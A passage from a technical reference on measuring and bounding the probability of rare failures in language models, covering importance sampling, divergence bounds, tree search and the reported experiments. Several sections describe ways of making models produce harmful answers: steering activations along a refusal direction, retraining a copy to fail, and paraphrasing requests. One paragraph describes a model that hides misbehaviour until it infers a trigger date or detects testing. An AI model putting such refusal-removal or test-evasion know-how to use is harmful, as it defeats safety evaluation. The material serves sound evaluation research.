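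The same weakness matters in training, where developers often train a language model to earn a high score from a reward model while limiting its KL divergence from the original model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, discuss the known problem that, if extreme scores are not rare enough, the model can reach any average score within any KL limit, however small, by moving a little probability onto outputs with extreme scores. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average score bounded, as long as the scores' tails fall off at least as fast as a stretched exponential. Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, likewise obtain tighter control from Rényi divergence given more information about the tails.

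The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to the lower orders, because equal numbers are different constraints. A proposal with a max divergence of ln 1,000 usually has a smaller divergence at order 2 and a smaller one still at order 1. In best-of-N sampling the difference is easy to calculate. Zhang and colleagues give the limit

D_α(q‖p) ≤ (1/(α − 1))·ln(N^α/(α(N − 1) + 1)).

For N = 1,000, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 6.2 nats, which corresponds to a mean ratio of about 500, compared with a maximum of 1,000. The order-2 bound is therefore q(F)²/500, which exceeds the cap's bound of q(F)/1,000 when more than half of the winning outputs are failures. If 90% of them are failures, the order-2 bound is 1.6 × 10⁻³ and the cap's bound is 9 × 10⁻⁴. The true failure probability μ would be 2.3 × 10⁻³ if the score always ranked failures first. If 5% are failures, the order-2 bound is 5 ×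 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the cap's bound.

### Many small changes to token probabilities

Rényi divergences of finite order help most when a proposal changes the probabilities of many tokens slightly. The cap of aᵀ on the likelihood ratio for T tokens covers the case where every token reaches its limit in the same direction. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so much of the change cancels.

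Mironov proves two facts that make use of this. Divergences of the same order add up over successive steps, even if each step depends on the earlier ones. And if every ratio at a step lies between 1/a and a, the divergence at that step is at most 2α(ln a)². He cites a sharper result that replaces the factor 2 by ½. Over T tokens the total is then at most αT(ln a)²/2. Putting this into the lower bound on μ and choosing the best α gives, by a calculation made for this reference,

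ln(1/μ) ≤ (√ln(1/q(F)) + ln a·√(T/2))².

Suppose a proposal changes each of 1,000 token probabilities by a factor of at most 1.05 in either direction, and 5% of its outputs are failures. The cap c for the whole output is 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10²¹, so the lower bound q(F)/c is only 3 × 10⁻²³. The lower bound from Rényi divergence is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

This proposal can also amplify failures much less than its cap suggests. By the same formula, a failure with μ = 10⁻⁶ can rise to at most about 10⁻³. The method also requires limits on both increases and decreases in a token's probability. The capping rule min(a·p, λ·u) limits only increases, so the evaluator would also have to keep each probability above p/a. Amplifying a failure that depends on one token still requires a large change in that token's probability, so a budget for the whole output suits such a failure better.

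### The opposite direction and effective sample size

All the lower bounds above use D(q‖p), which is large when the proposal favours outputs that the target rarely produces. The accuracy of ordinary importance sampling depends on D(p‖q), which is large when the proposal neglects outputs that the target does produce. Exchanging p and q in the inequality for q(F) gives an upper bound,

μ ≤ (exp(D_α(p‖q))·q(F))^((α−1)/α),

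which at infinite order becomes μ ≤ C·q(F), the earlier result for a weight ceiling C.

The order-2 divergence in this direction determines the second moment of the importance weights. Their average square under the proposal is

Σ q(y)·w(y)² = Σ p(y)²/q(y) = exp(D₂(p‖q)).

The weights have a mean of 1 and a second moment of exp(D₂(p‖q)), so their variance is exp(D₂(p‖q)) − 1, which is the chi-square divergence of p from q. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that importance sampling is accurate for every bounded quantity once the number of samples is much larger than the second moment. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, where n weighted samples are roughly equivalent to n·exp(−D₂(p‖q)) samples from the target. In the example with three outputs, the effective sample size is 1/1.65, or 61%, of n. In practice, statisticians estimate it from the weights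 as (Σ w)²/Σ w².

This figure can mislead an evaluator of rare failures, because it concerns averages over all outputs. Sampling from the target itself gives an effective sample size of 100%, although 1,000 samples would almost never contain a failure with μ = 10⁻⁶. The relevant comparison is between the proposal and the target's failures alone, p(y|F). The relative variance of μ̂ is

(exp(D₂(p(·|F)‖q)) − 1)/n.

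In the first importance-sampling example, where the proposal failed with probability 0.1, the exponential is 1/0.1 = 10. With 1,000 samples, the relative standard error is therefore √((10 − 1)/1,000) ≈ 9.5%, as found earlier.

Beh and colleagues prove a related bound for order 1, q(F) ≥ exp(−D₁(p(·|F)‖q)). If this divergence between the target's failures and the proposal is small, the proposal must fail often. A proposal that fails often can still have a large divergence, as the example with failures A and B showed.

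### How many samples an estimate needs

The second moment often overestimates the number of samples needed, because a few very large weights can dominate it even if they hardly affect a typical experiment. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about exp(D₁(p‖q)) samples are usually necessary and sufficient. For a rare event F, p(·|F) replaces p.

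One of their examples estimates averages over 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, using 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal. By their formulas, the KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 samples, while the second moment of the weights is about 2.8 million. The KL-based sample estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about 50 in either direction, because the logarithm of the weight has a typical spread of about 3.9 nats.

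The spread of the log ratios can matter more than their average. The failures A and B are equally likely, but the proposal q produces them with probabilities 0.1 and 10⁻⁹, so the ratios of p(·|F) to q are 5 and 500 million. The exponential of the KL divergence is the geometric mean of these ratios, 50,000, but an evaluator who draws 50,000 samples has only a 0.005% chance of seeing B. The logarithms lie 9.2 nats on either side of their mean, so the theorem guarantees accuracy only well above 500 million samples. Beh and colleagues' exact condition requires the same number, and they attribute such gaps to the fact that KL divergence averages the logarithms.

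### Why a sampled divergence can look too small

An evaluator cannot detect this by estimating the divergence from the same samples. If only A appears, all the failures have equal weights. Their estimated second moment relative to μ̂² is then about 10, which would normally indicate an excellent proposal, but the true value relative to μ² is 250 million. Similarly, the estimated KL divergence is 2.3 nats instead of 10.8.

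Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking how much of the total weight the largest single weight carries, but they also construct a case where this check fails. The proposal picks uniformly from N points, and the target puts just over half of its probability on one of them. With N = 1,000,000 and 1,000 samples, the proposal misses that point 99.9% of the time. Every observed weight is then 0.5, so the largest carries a thousandth of the total. The version of effective sample size in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), which uses KL divergence instead of the order-2 Rényi divergence, would be the full 1,000, because it too depends only on how unequal the observed weights are.

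The one warning sign in that case is that the exact weights average 0.5 when they should average 1. This check has almost no power for rare failures, because leaving out failure B then lowers the expected average by only 5 × 10⁻⁷. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to adjust their proposal during training. This can correct unequal weights among the failures found, but it cannot reveal a kind of failure that never appears.

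Underestimating the divergence in the other direction, D(q‖p), can invalidate a lower bound, although missing B does not. Suppose the proposal produces some output with probability 10⁻⁶ and the target produces it with probability 10⁻¹⁸. This output adds 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 1,000,000 to the mean of the likelihood ratio q/p, but 1,000 samples will almost certainly not include it. The evaluator would then underestimate D₂(q‖p) and could report a bound above μ. A limit on D_α(q‖p) therefore has to hold by construction, as a cap does.

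### How sensitive a rare probability is to the model

Dupuis and colleagues use these inequalities to find how much the probability of a rare event can change when a model's parameters change slightly. They measure sensitivity as the rate at which ln μ changes with a parameter. Estimating this rate directly would require a separate rare-event simulation for each event. A standard bound based on the Cramér–Rao inequality avoids these simulations, but it grows like 1/√μ and so is almost useless for rare events.

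They instead apply the Rényi bounds to two models with nearby parameter values, and increase the order as the difference between the values shrinks. In the limit the sensitivity is at most the smallest value, over s > 0, of

(H(s) + ln(1/μ))/s.

Here H(s) is the logarithm of the average of exp(s·g), and g is the rate at which ln p(y) changes with the parameter. The bound depends on the event only through μ, so one calculation covers all equally rare events.

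For a normal distribution with variance 1, where the parameter is the mean, H(s) is s²/2 and the bound is √(2·ln(1/μ)). For μ = 10⁻⁶ this is 5.3, while the Cramér–Rao bound is 1,000. The event that the variable exceeds 4.75 has this probability, and we calculated its true sensitivity to be 4.95. In more complicated models H(s) is difficult to estimate, because outputs with a very large g can dominate the average. Dupuis and colleagues therefore also derive a simpler bound that needs only the variance of g and a known upper limit on g.

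## Building proposals that reach the failures, and what experiments found

The bound q(F)/c is valid for any capped proposal, but it is close to zero if the proposal seldom fails. Researchers have made failures more common by searching for prompts that cause them, altering a model's internal activations, and retraining its weights. The experiments below all produced importance-sampling estimates without capping the likelihood ratio, but these estimates still show how far a proposal can raise the failure rate and how closely its failures resemble the target model's.

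### Scarce failures and uneven weights

An importance-sampling estimate can be noisy because the proposal rarely fails, or because its failures have very different weights. Yang and colleagues separate these two causes. The relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by μ²) is

(1/n)·[(1 − q(F))/q(F) + χ²/q(F)],

where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the target's failures, p(y|F), from the proposal's failures, q(y|F). The scarcity term, (1 − q(F))/q(F), is zero when every output from the proposal is a failure. The unevenness term, χ²/q(F), is zero when the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor.

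In the earlier example, the proposal produces failure A with probability 0.1 and failure B with probability 10⁻⁹, although both are equally likely under the target. The scarcity term is 9, and the unevenness term is about 250 million. A proposal that produced A and B with probability 0.05 each would have the same scarcity term and an unevenness term of zero, so 1,000 samples would give a relative standard error of 9.5%.

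Having few sampled failures harms the capped bound as much as it harms an estimate, because the evaluator needs failures to count. Sampling some kinds of failure much less than others harms the bound far less. In this example, the capped bound loses half of μ by missing B, whereas the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of nearly 30 million. A proposal that concentrates on a few kinds of failure can therefore work well for a lower bound if those kinds make up a good share of μ.

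### Searching for prompts that cause failures

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They used random prompts and treated the output of a single target token as the "failure". The prompts came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, random English words and fragments of Python code. For each model and distribution, they tested up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities with 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

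One of their proposals keeps the tokens of the prompt independent. It multiplies the probability of token x at position i by

exp(sᵢ(x)/τ)

and rescales, where sᵢ(x) estimates how much that token raises the logit of the target token, and τ controls the strength of the change. The estimate comes from the model's gradients. This proposal cannot represent combinations, such as a target token that becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the prompt match. A second proposal therefore multiplies the probability of the whole prompt by exp(M(x)/τ), where M(x) is the target token's logit after prompt x. Sampling from it requires a random walk that replaces one token of the prompt at a time.

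Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, v − ln v − 1, where v is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, and one that is about four times too low or eleven times too high scores 1.5.

| Model | Best constant guess | Independent tokens | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

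The constant guess represents plain sampling, which would almost never find a failure within this budget. The independent-token proposal did worse on deeper models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. The scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. An evaluator studying a real failure would not have such probabilities.

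Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to mathematics by varying the numbers in word problems from a school-level benchmark. The models' mistakes clustered on a few values. In one problem, about 82% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, came from particular numbers, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43. The team found these inputs with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of inputs, shifts the sampling distribution towards those that caused failures, and repeats. The clustering made the savings of up to 156-fold possible, because if mistakes were spread evenly over the inputs, no choice of inputs could make them more common.

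Based on these estimates, Kim and colleagues also report that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks can have substantially different failure rates.

### Failures that the search never finds

Wu and Hilton point out a limitation of their own method: importance sampling over prompts can't count failures it never produces, so it is at least as hard as finding one prompt that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If one particular hash counts as a failure, nobody can find an input that produces it, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random, which gives about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

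The objection also applies to a model that conceals its behaviour. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. An evaluator could change the dates on the news articles in the prompt, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested. Hilton suggests randomising the details that the evaluator cannot fake convincingly, such as the name of the president, so that at least a few prompts are convincing. An estimation method would then have to detect the small risk that these few prompts create, which importance sampling can do only if it finds one of them.

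The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* concludes that importance sampling gives no positive estimate when failing inputs are too hard to find. The center is developing methods that analyse a model's internals without needing to find a failure. The center acknowledged in its earlier theoretical post that these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments, and in October 2025 Hilton said the sampling methods were still ahead.

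The objection does not invalidate a lower bound, because missing a failure can only make the bound smaller. But the bound can be far too low, and the proposal's samples do not show by how much. Suppose a model has one kind of failure with probability 10⁻⁹, which the proposal amplifies well, and another with probability 10⁻⁴, which the proposal never produces. The bound then cannot exceed 10⁻⁹, about 100,000 times smaller than the true μ. Plain sampling would have a 95% chance of finding the more common failure within 30,000 outputs. An evaluator should therefore also run plain sampling when feasible, especially since a proposal may suppress some failures while it amplifies others.

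### Steering a model away from refusal

When the prompt is fixed and the outputs are random, the evaluator has to change how the model generates them. Angell and colleagues did this for 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse. They used the plain requests, without wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A small language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a failure.

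They began with plain sampling on five models, to see how many requests ever led to a failure.

| Model | Requests with a failure when the model always takes the most likely token | Requests with a failure in 10,000 random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can reverse a comparison between models. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

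To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues used a known technique called activation steering, in four steps:

1. Average the model's internal activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction d associated with refusal.
2. While the model writes, reduce the part of each activation that lies along d. An activation h becomes h − s·d(d·h), where d has length 1 and the strength s lies between 0 and 1.
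3. At each token, mix the steered model's probabilities with a share ε of the target's.
4. After a chosen number of tokens, switch back to the target model for the rest of the output.

Switching back to the target model helps keep the weights even, because every token sampled after the switch has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so doesn't change the weight.

Stronger steering produces more failures, but they become less like the target's own. The best settings therefore lie somewhere in between, and Angell and colleagues chose them by a version of the cross-entropy method. They looked for the settings whose proposal has the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one, p(y|F). They first drew k outputs with randomly chosen settings. For any candidate proposal q they then computed

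−(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ)·1[yᵢ ∈ F]·ln q(yᵢ)

and kept the candidate with the lowest value. The sum favours proposals that give high probability to the observed failures, especially to failures that are common under the target. It requires no new text for each candidate, only the probability of the existing outputs. They selected the settings on 10% of the requests and used the same settings for all 313.

On every model, the chosen proposal had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other steering strengths. With 1,000 samples per request, its estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method is 10 to 20 times more efficient overall, and report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴.

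The experiments also included harmless prompts, with 20 leading questions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (inventing facts). On the two models tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviours.

### Noisy reference values and reworded requests

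The comparison with 10,000 plain samples is weak evidence for the rarest failures. A failure with probability 10⁻⁴ appears about once in 10,000 samples, which leaves its probability very uncertain. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference values are unreliable in this range.

They also left out the requests for which plain sampling found no failure, which biases the remaining reference values upwards. If μ is 10⁻⁵, 10,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure. If they do, the reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, ten times the true value. The experiment therefore supports the savings for probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ and above, but cannot confirm much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 mentioned earlier.

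The effect of rewording a request is easier to check, because some rewordings fail often. Grok-3, a model from xAI, wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, the estimated failure probability of Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 with the most harmful paraphrase. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate, but plain sampling confirmed the overall pattern. On 100 requests with 100 outputs each, the share of requests that led to at least one failure changed as follows.

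| Model | Original request | Paraphrase with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Choosing a better prompt can thus help more than building a better proposal. If a paraphrase fails 19% of the time, 20 plain samples have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. The resulting bound applies only to that paraphrase, and it needs the usual correction for multiple comparisons if it is the highest of several.

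Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. If a share G of the tested requests has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Gⁿ. They estimated G on 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, and the forecasts fitted the other 70% well. Because they split the paraphrases at random, nearly every original request had versions in both groups, so the test shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings but not necessarily for new subjects.

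### Training a proposal without examples of failure

Angell and colleagues need some failing outputs to choose their settings, but at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, even a steered model may produce none. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which retrains a copy of the target model to fail more often. The judge still determines what counts as a failure, but a separate score, the surrogate, guides the training.

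The surrogate must give useful feedback before any failure occurs. In the main experiments, an output fails if it contains a particular token v. The surrogate is the average of ln q(v) over all positions, where q(v) is the proposal's probability of v given the text so far. Training can raise this average even if v has never appeared.

A surrogate may cover more than the failure. If the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could reward any delete command. Some of the resulting outputs would not be failures, but the judge discards these, so they waste only computation. A surrogate that misses some failures is worse for estimation, because the proposal may then rarely sample them and give them very large weights.

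At each step, the training draws 128 outputs from the current proposal and adjusts its weights to increase the average of

S(y) − κ·K(y).

Here S(y) is the surrogate, κ is the strength of a penalty, and K(y) is the sum over all positions of the KL divergence between the proposal's and the target's next-token probabilities. Yang and colleagues train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for 300 steps using 38,400 outputs. They then freeze the proposal and draw new samples for the estimate.

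Without the penalty, training tends to concentrate on the failures that are easiest to produce. Other failures become rarer in the samples, so later steps are even less likely to find them. The χ² in the variance formula measures this unevenness directly, but samples from the proposal can badly underestimate it, as in the example with A and B. The KL divergence of the proposal from the target is much easier to estimate because it depends mostly on outputs that the proposal produces often. Penalising this divergence cannot recover failures that the surrogate misses.

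The right penalty strength κ differs between failures and changes during training. If κ is too small, the proposal collapses onto a few outputs and the estimate is far too low, but if κ is too large, the proposal rarely produces failures. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust κ after every batch, raising it when the weights are too uneven, as measured by effective sample size, and lowering it when they are more even than necessary. The rule uses the weights of all outputs until 10% of a batch are failures, and then uses only the weights of the failures.

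### Tests on events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues used 319 artificial events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, because real failures this rare have no reliable reference values. In 246 of them, a particular token had to appear somewhere in the output. Most such tokens are harmless, but each can occur at many positions and after many different texts, so a proposal has to cover many ways of producing it. The true probabilities are easy to estimate because the target assigns a probability to the token at every position, whether or not it appears. About a million ordinary outputs gave reference values accurate to about 1% for the rarest tokens.

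The table shows how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The tokens tested had probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small.

| Output length | Samples from the trained proposal | Plain samples | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660 times |
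| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949 times |

The saving stayed above 800-fold at every other accuracy level plotted. Gemma-2, a Google model about 20 times as large as GPT-2 Small, needed 1,445 samples for ten-token outputs, four times as many as the smaller model.

For more common events, training the proposal takes more computation than it saves. One set of tests required three given words to appear in a fixed order. When this had a probability of 0.26%, Iterative Unalignment took about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. The two methods needed equal computation at a probability somewhere between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and at 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ plain sampling needed 35 times as much as Iterative Unalignment. The reduction was smaller, at most 11-fold, when the three words could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover every ordering.

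With only 128 samples per estimate, the error remained large. For the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the 95th percentile of the error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15 in either direction. If an estimate is 15 times too low, the Markov bound at 95% confidence, which divides the estimate by 20, will be 300 times smaller than μ.

Yang and colleagues chose this error measure because mean squared error can make a bad estimator look good. An estimate near zero has a relative squared error of at most 1, while plain sampling with n outputs averages about 1/(nμ), which is huge when μ is tiny. The estimates for one token with probability around 10⁻¹⁰ were the worst in the test and mostly too low, yet they improved the most over plain sampling in mean squared error.

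The artificial events also gave the method an unusually good surrogate, which targeted exactly the token that defined the event. To test a less exact match, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and then changed the event. The error grew when other words also counted as the event, and when the event required additional words. Developers will rarely have an exact surrogate for a real failure such as deleting a database, so the savings there could be much smaller.

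Yang and colleagues also tried versions of the cross-entropy method that used the same surrogate only to rank sampled outputs and learn from the best. On outputs of 50 tokens, these versions gave no measurable saving over plain sampling, which suggests that the detailed feedback from the surrogate's gradients matters.

### Adding a hard cap

None of these methods imposes a hard cap, and the KL penalty in Iterative Unalignment does not replace one. We worked out the following additions for this reference.

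Most of the methods could report a lower confidence bound even without a cap. Kim et al., Angell et al., Yang et al., and Wu and Hilton (with their independent-token proposal) can all compute exact weights, so thinning or betting would apply. Yang et al. already draw new samples after fixing the proposal. Angell et al. would need to do the same for the requests they used to choose their settings.

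A cap is easiest to add when the evaluator chooses the inputs. Kim and colleagues start from a uniform distribution over N possible problems, so the cap is N times the highest probability the proposal gives any problem. For example, choosing two numbers from 1 to 100 gives 10,000 possible problems, and if the proposal gives each a probability of at most 1%, the cap is 100. The model still samples its outputs as usual, so the evaluator does not need token probabilities and could test a model through a paid interface. Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of problems overall, and 1% of the problems account for 82% of the failures. Sampling evenly from that 1% gives a cap of 100 and a failure rate of 8.2%. Before allowing for sampling error, the lower bound is 0.082/100 = 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 82% of the overall failure rate μ.

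An evaluator can also compute the exact cap for Wu and Hilton's independent-token proposal by multiplying together the largest ratio at each position. For a prompt of 30 tokens, a total cap of 1,000 allows an average factor of 1.26 per position, which the evaluator can enforce by increasing τ. Their random walk is less suitable because successive prompts depend on each other and only approximately follow the intended distribution, so a Clopper–Pearson limit on q(F) would not be valid.

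Angell and colleagues' steered model can serve as the less safe model in the per-token capping rule. Mixing in a share of the target does not cap the likelihood ratio, but switching back to the target limits the problem to the first few tokens. If the switch comes after five tokens, a cap of 3.98 on each gives a total cap of 1,000. A shared cap of 1,000 would instead let the evaluator use most of it on the token that decides whether the model refuses. When μ is 10⁻⁴, the capped proposal can fail on at most 10% of outputs. With 100 failures in 1,000 samples, the lower bound on μ would be 8.5 × 10⁻⁵.

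The model trained by Yang and colleagues could also serve as the proposal, with a budget charged at the realised ratio because the decisive token can appear anywhere. The cap would have to be much larger. One token with a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ appeared in 26% of the proposal's outputs, about 18 million times as often. If a cap of 10⁸ left this rate unchanged, 1,000 samples would give a bound of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, a sixth of μ. A cap of one million would limit the proposal's failure rate to 1.4%, but 14 failures in 1,000 samples at that rate would give a higher bound, 8.5 × 10⁻⁹. In practice the rate would be lower, because unrelated changes in the trained model's wording can also use up part of the budget.

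## Other ways to bound or estimate the same probability

An evaluator who can read token probabilities can also compute a lower bound on μ without any sampling error. Since μ is the sum of p(y) over all failing outputs, the sum over the distinct failures found so far cannot exceed μ, however the evaluator found them.

This bound is a special case of the cap inequality (the derivation was made for this reference). The proposal q is the target model restricted to S, the set of failures found. As with the ideal proposal, q(F) is 1, and q(F)/c equals p(S), so the evaluator does not need to sample.

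### Searching the tree of possible outputs

Nazeri and colleagues search for failures in the tree of everything the model could write. Each node is a partial text, each branch adds a token, and the probability of a node is the product of the token probabilities leading to it. If their judge labels a partial text harmful, it must also label every continuation harmful. A judge that checks for forbidden phrases has this property. When the search reaches a harmful partial text, it adds the probability of that node, which covers all its continuations, to the bound.

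The search always extends the partial text with the highest score. The score is the text's probability times a measure of how closely the model's internal activations point towards harmful answers, plus a bonus for short texts. Nazeri and colleagues find this direction from a difference in average activations, much as Angell and colleagues did, but use 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers written by an unrestricted model. The search uses half of the budget, and the other half goes to completing promising texts with the most likely next tokens. A misleading direction wastes the budget but cannot make the bound too high.

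With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search gave bounds above zero in most tests where plain sampling found nothing. The table shows selected results for several harmful requests.

| Model | Temperature | Lower bound from the search | Failures in plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | None |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | None |
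| Phi-4 | 0.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first request | 0.2 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second request | 1.0 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.6% of outputs |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third request | 1.0 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10% of outputs |

The last two rows come from appendix experiments in which failures were common enough for plain sampling to find. Plain sampling gave Clopper–Pearson lower limits of 2.4% and 2.7%, which are about six million and 50 trillion times higher, respectively, than the bounds from the search. The other bounds may also be far below the true probabilities, but plain sampling was too limited to show it.

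The bounds also depend heavily on the search settings. For the first request to Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1, the bound was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 10 candidate tokens at each step and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ with 20.

A bound of 10⁻³⁴ proves that a failure is possible but has no practical consequence by itself. At a billion queries a day, a failure with that probability would occur on average once in 10²⁵ days. The failing outputs may be more useful than the bound, because developers can use them for training. In one experiment, the search found an odd opening token after which the model gave harmful answers. The token was rare but always among the ten most likely.

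### Bounds on both sides

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, explore the same kind of tree but also keep track of what they have not yet explored. At any moment, let V be the total probability of the outputs that the judge has marked as failures, and U the total probability of the texts that are still unresolved. Then

V ≤ μ ≤ V + U.

The program always extends the most probable unresolved text. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text per run of the model can resolve every text above a given probability in fewer runs. The judge only needs to classify complete outputs, so it can be any deterministic classifier.

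The BEAVER paper tests five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each test had 300 prompts, which included instructions designed to defeat the model's safeguards, and limited outputs to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky once the lower bound on μ exceeded 10%. For comparison, a sampling method drew ordinary outputs and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 prompts as risky and the sampling method certified 52. Over all five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampling method for toxicity, but 1.2 times as many for insecure code.

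The upper bounds are much too loose for rare failures. On insecure code, an average of 15% of the probability was still unresolved after about 6,100 runs of Qwen3-4B per prompt, so the average upper bound on μ was at least 15%. The same number of runs would produce about 190 complete 32-token outputs. If none of these failed, the rule of three would put μ below 1.6% with 95% confidence.

Extending the most probable text first also suits common failures better than rare ones. If a model nearly always refuses, the program explores refusals first and reaches a harmful opening with probability 10⁻⁶ only after extending every more probable text. Nazeri and colleagues use activations to avoid this delay. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 prompts with similar budgets, BEAVER certified more prompts as risky in every test, including 47 compared with 20 for toxic text from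 Gemma-3-12B. Since the threshold was again 10%, this comparison does not show which method is better for rare failures.

Both methods are exact only for the token probabilities that the evaluator records. Wadhwa and colleagues found that two identical runs classified three to six of 300 prompts differently, because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities.

Bounds for single prompts can also support a claim about a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random and applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number certified as risky. In the email test, at least 42% of the possible prompts were risky for every model, with 95% confidence. Each risky prompt has a failure probability above 10%, so the average failure probability over all prompts is at least 4.2% (calculated for this reference).

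### Memorised text

Adding up the probabilities of individual outputs works best when a few outputs hold most of the failure probability, as with text that a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give a model 50 tokens from its training data and ask how likely it is to continue with the next 50. A single run gives the exact probability of a word-for-word copy. But a copy with a different dash or spelling can raise the same copyright or privacy concerns, so they also count continuations within five token edits of the original. There are too many of these to check one by one, since substituting just two tokens gives more than 10¹² variants.

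Their method is a form of beam search:

1. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations.
2. Extend each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and again keep the best 20.
3. At the last token, keep all of the up to 800 complete continuations.
4. Add up the probabilities of those close enough to the original.

This takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples. Cooper and colleagues estimate that plain sampling would need about 100,000 samples to measure a probability of 0.001 reliably. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound was about 0.01, which was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples. For another, the exact copy had a probability of 0.14, and the bound including near copies was 0.72.

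The method finds so much of the probability because beam search explores continuations that rarely depart from the model's first choice of token, and any likely output must be of this kind. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of at least 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least about 0.87. At most nine of its tokens can differ from the model's first choice, since each such token has a probability of at most one half.

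For Llama 2 70B, counting near copies as well as exact ones put another 1,606 passages from the novel above the probability threshold of 0.001. For 1,289 of them, the exact copy had zero probability under the sampling settings.

### When a failure has many wordings

Unlike memorised text, any one wording of a harmful answer that the model composes itself can be very improbable. If each of its 50 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and a million such answers together have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹. The total probability of failure can still be much higher, because there are so many possible wordings.

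Suppose a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ is spread evenly over W wordings, and a search finds 1,000 of them. The table compares the sum of those 1,000 wordings' probabilities with the bound from a capped proposal that makes every wording 1,000 times as likely, when 100 of 1,000 sampled outputs are failures.

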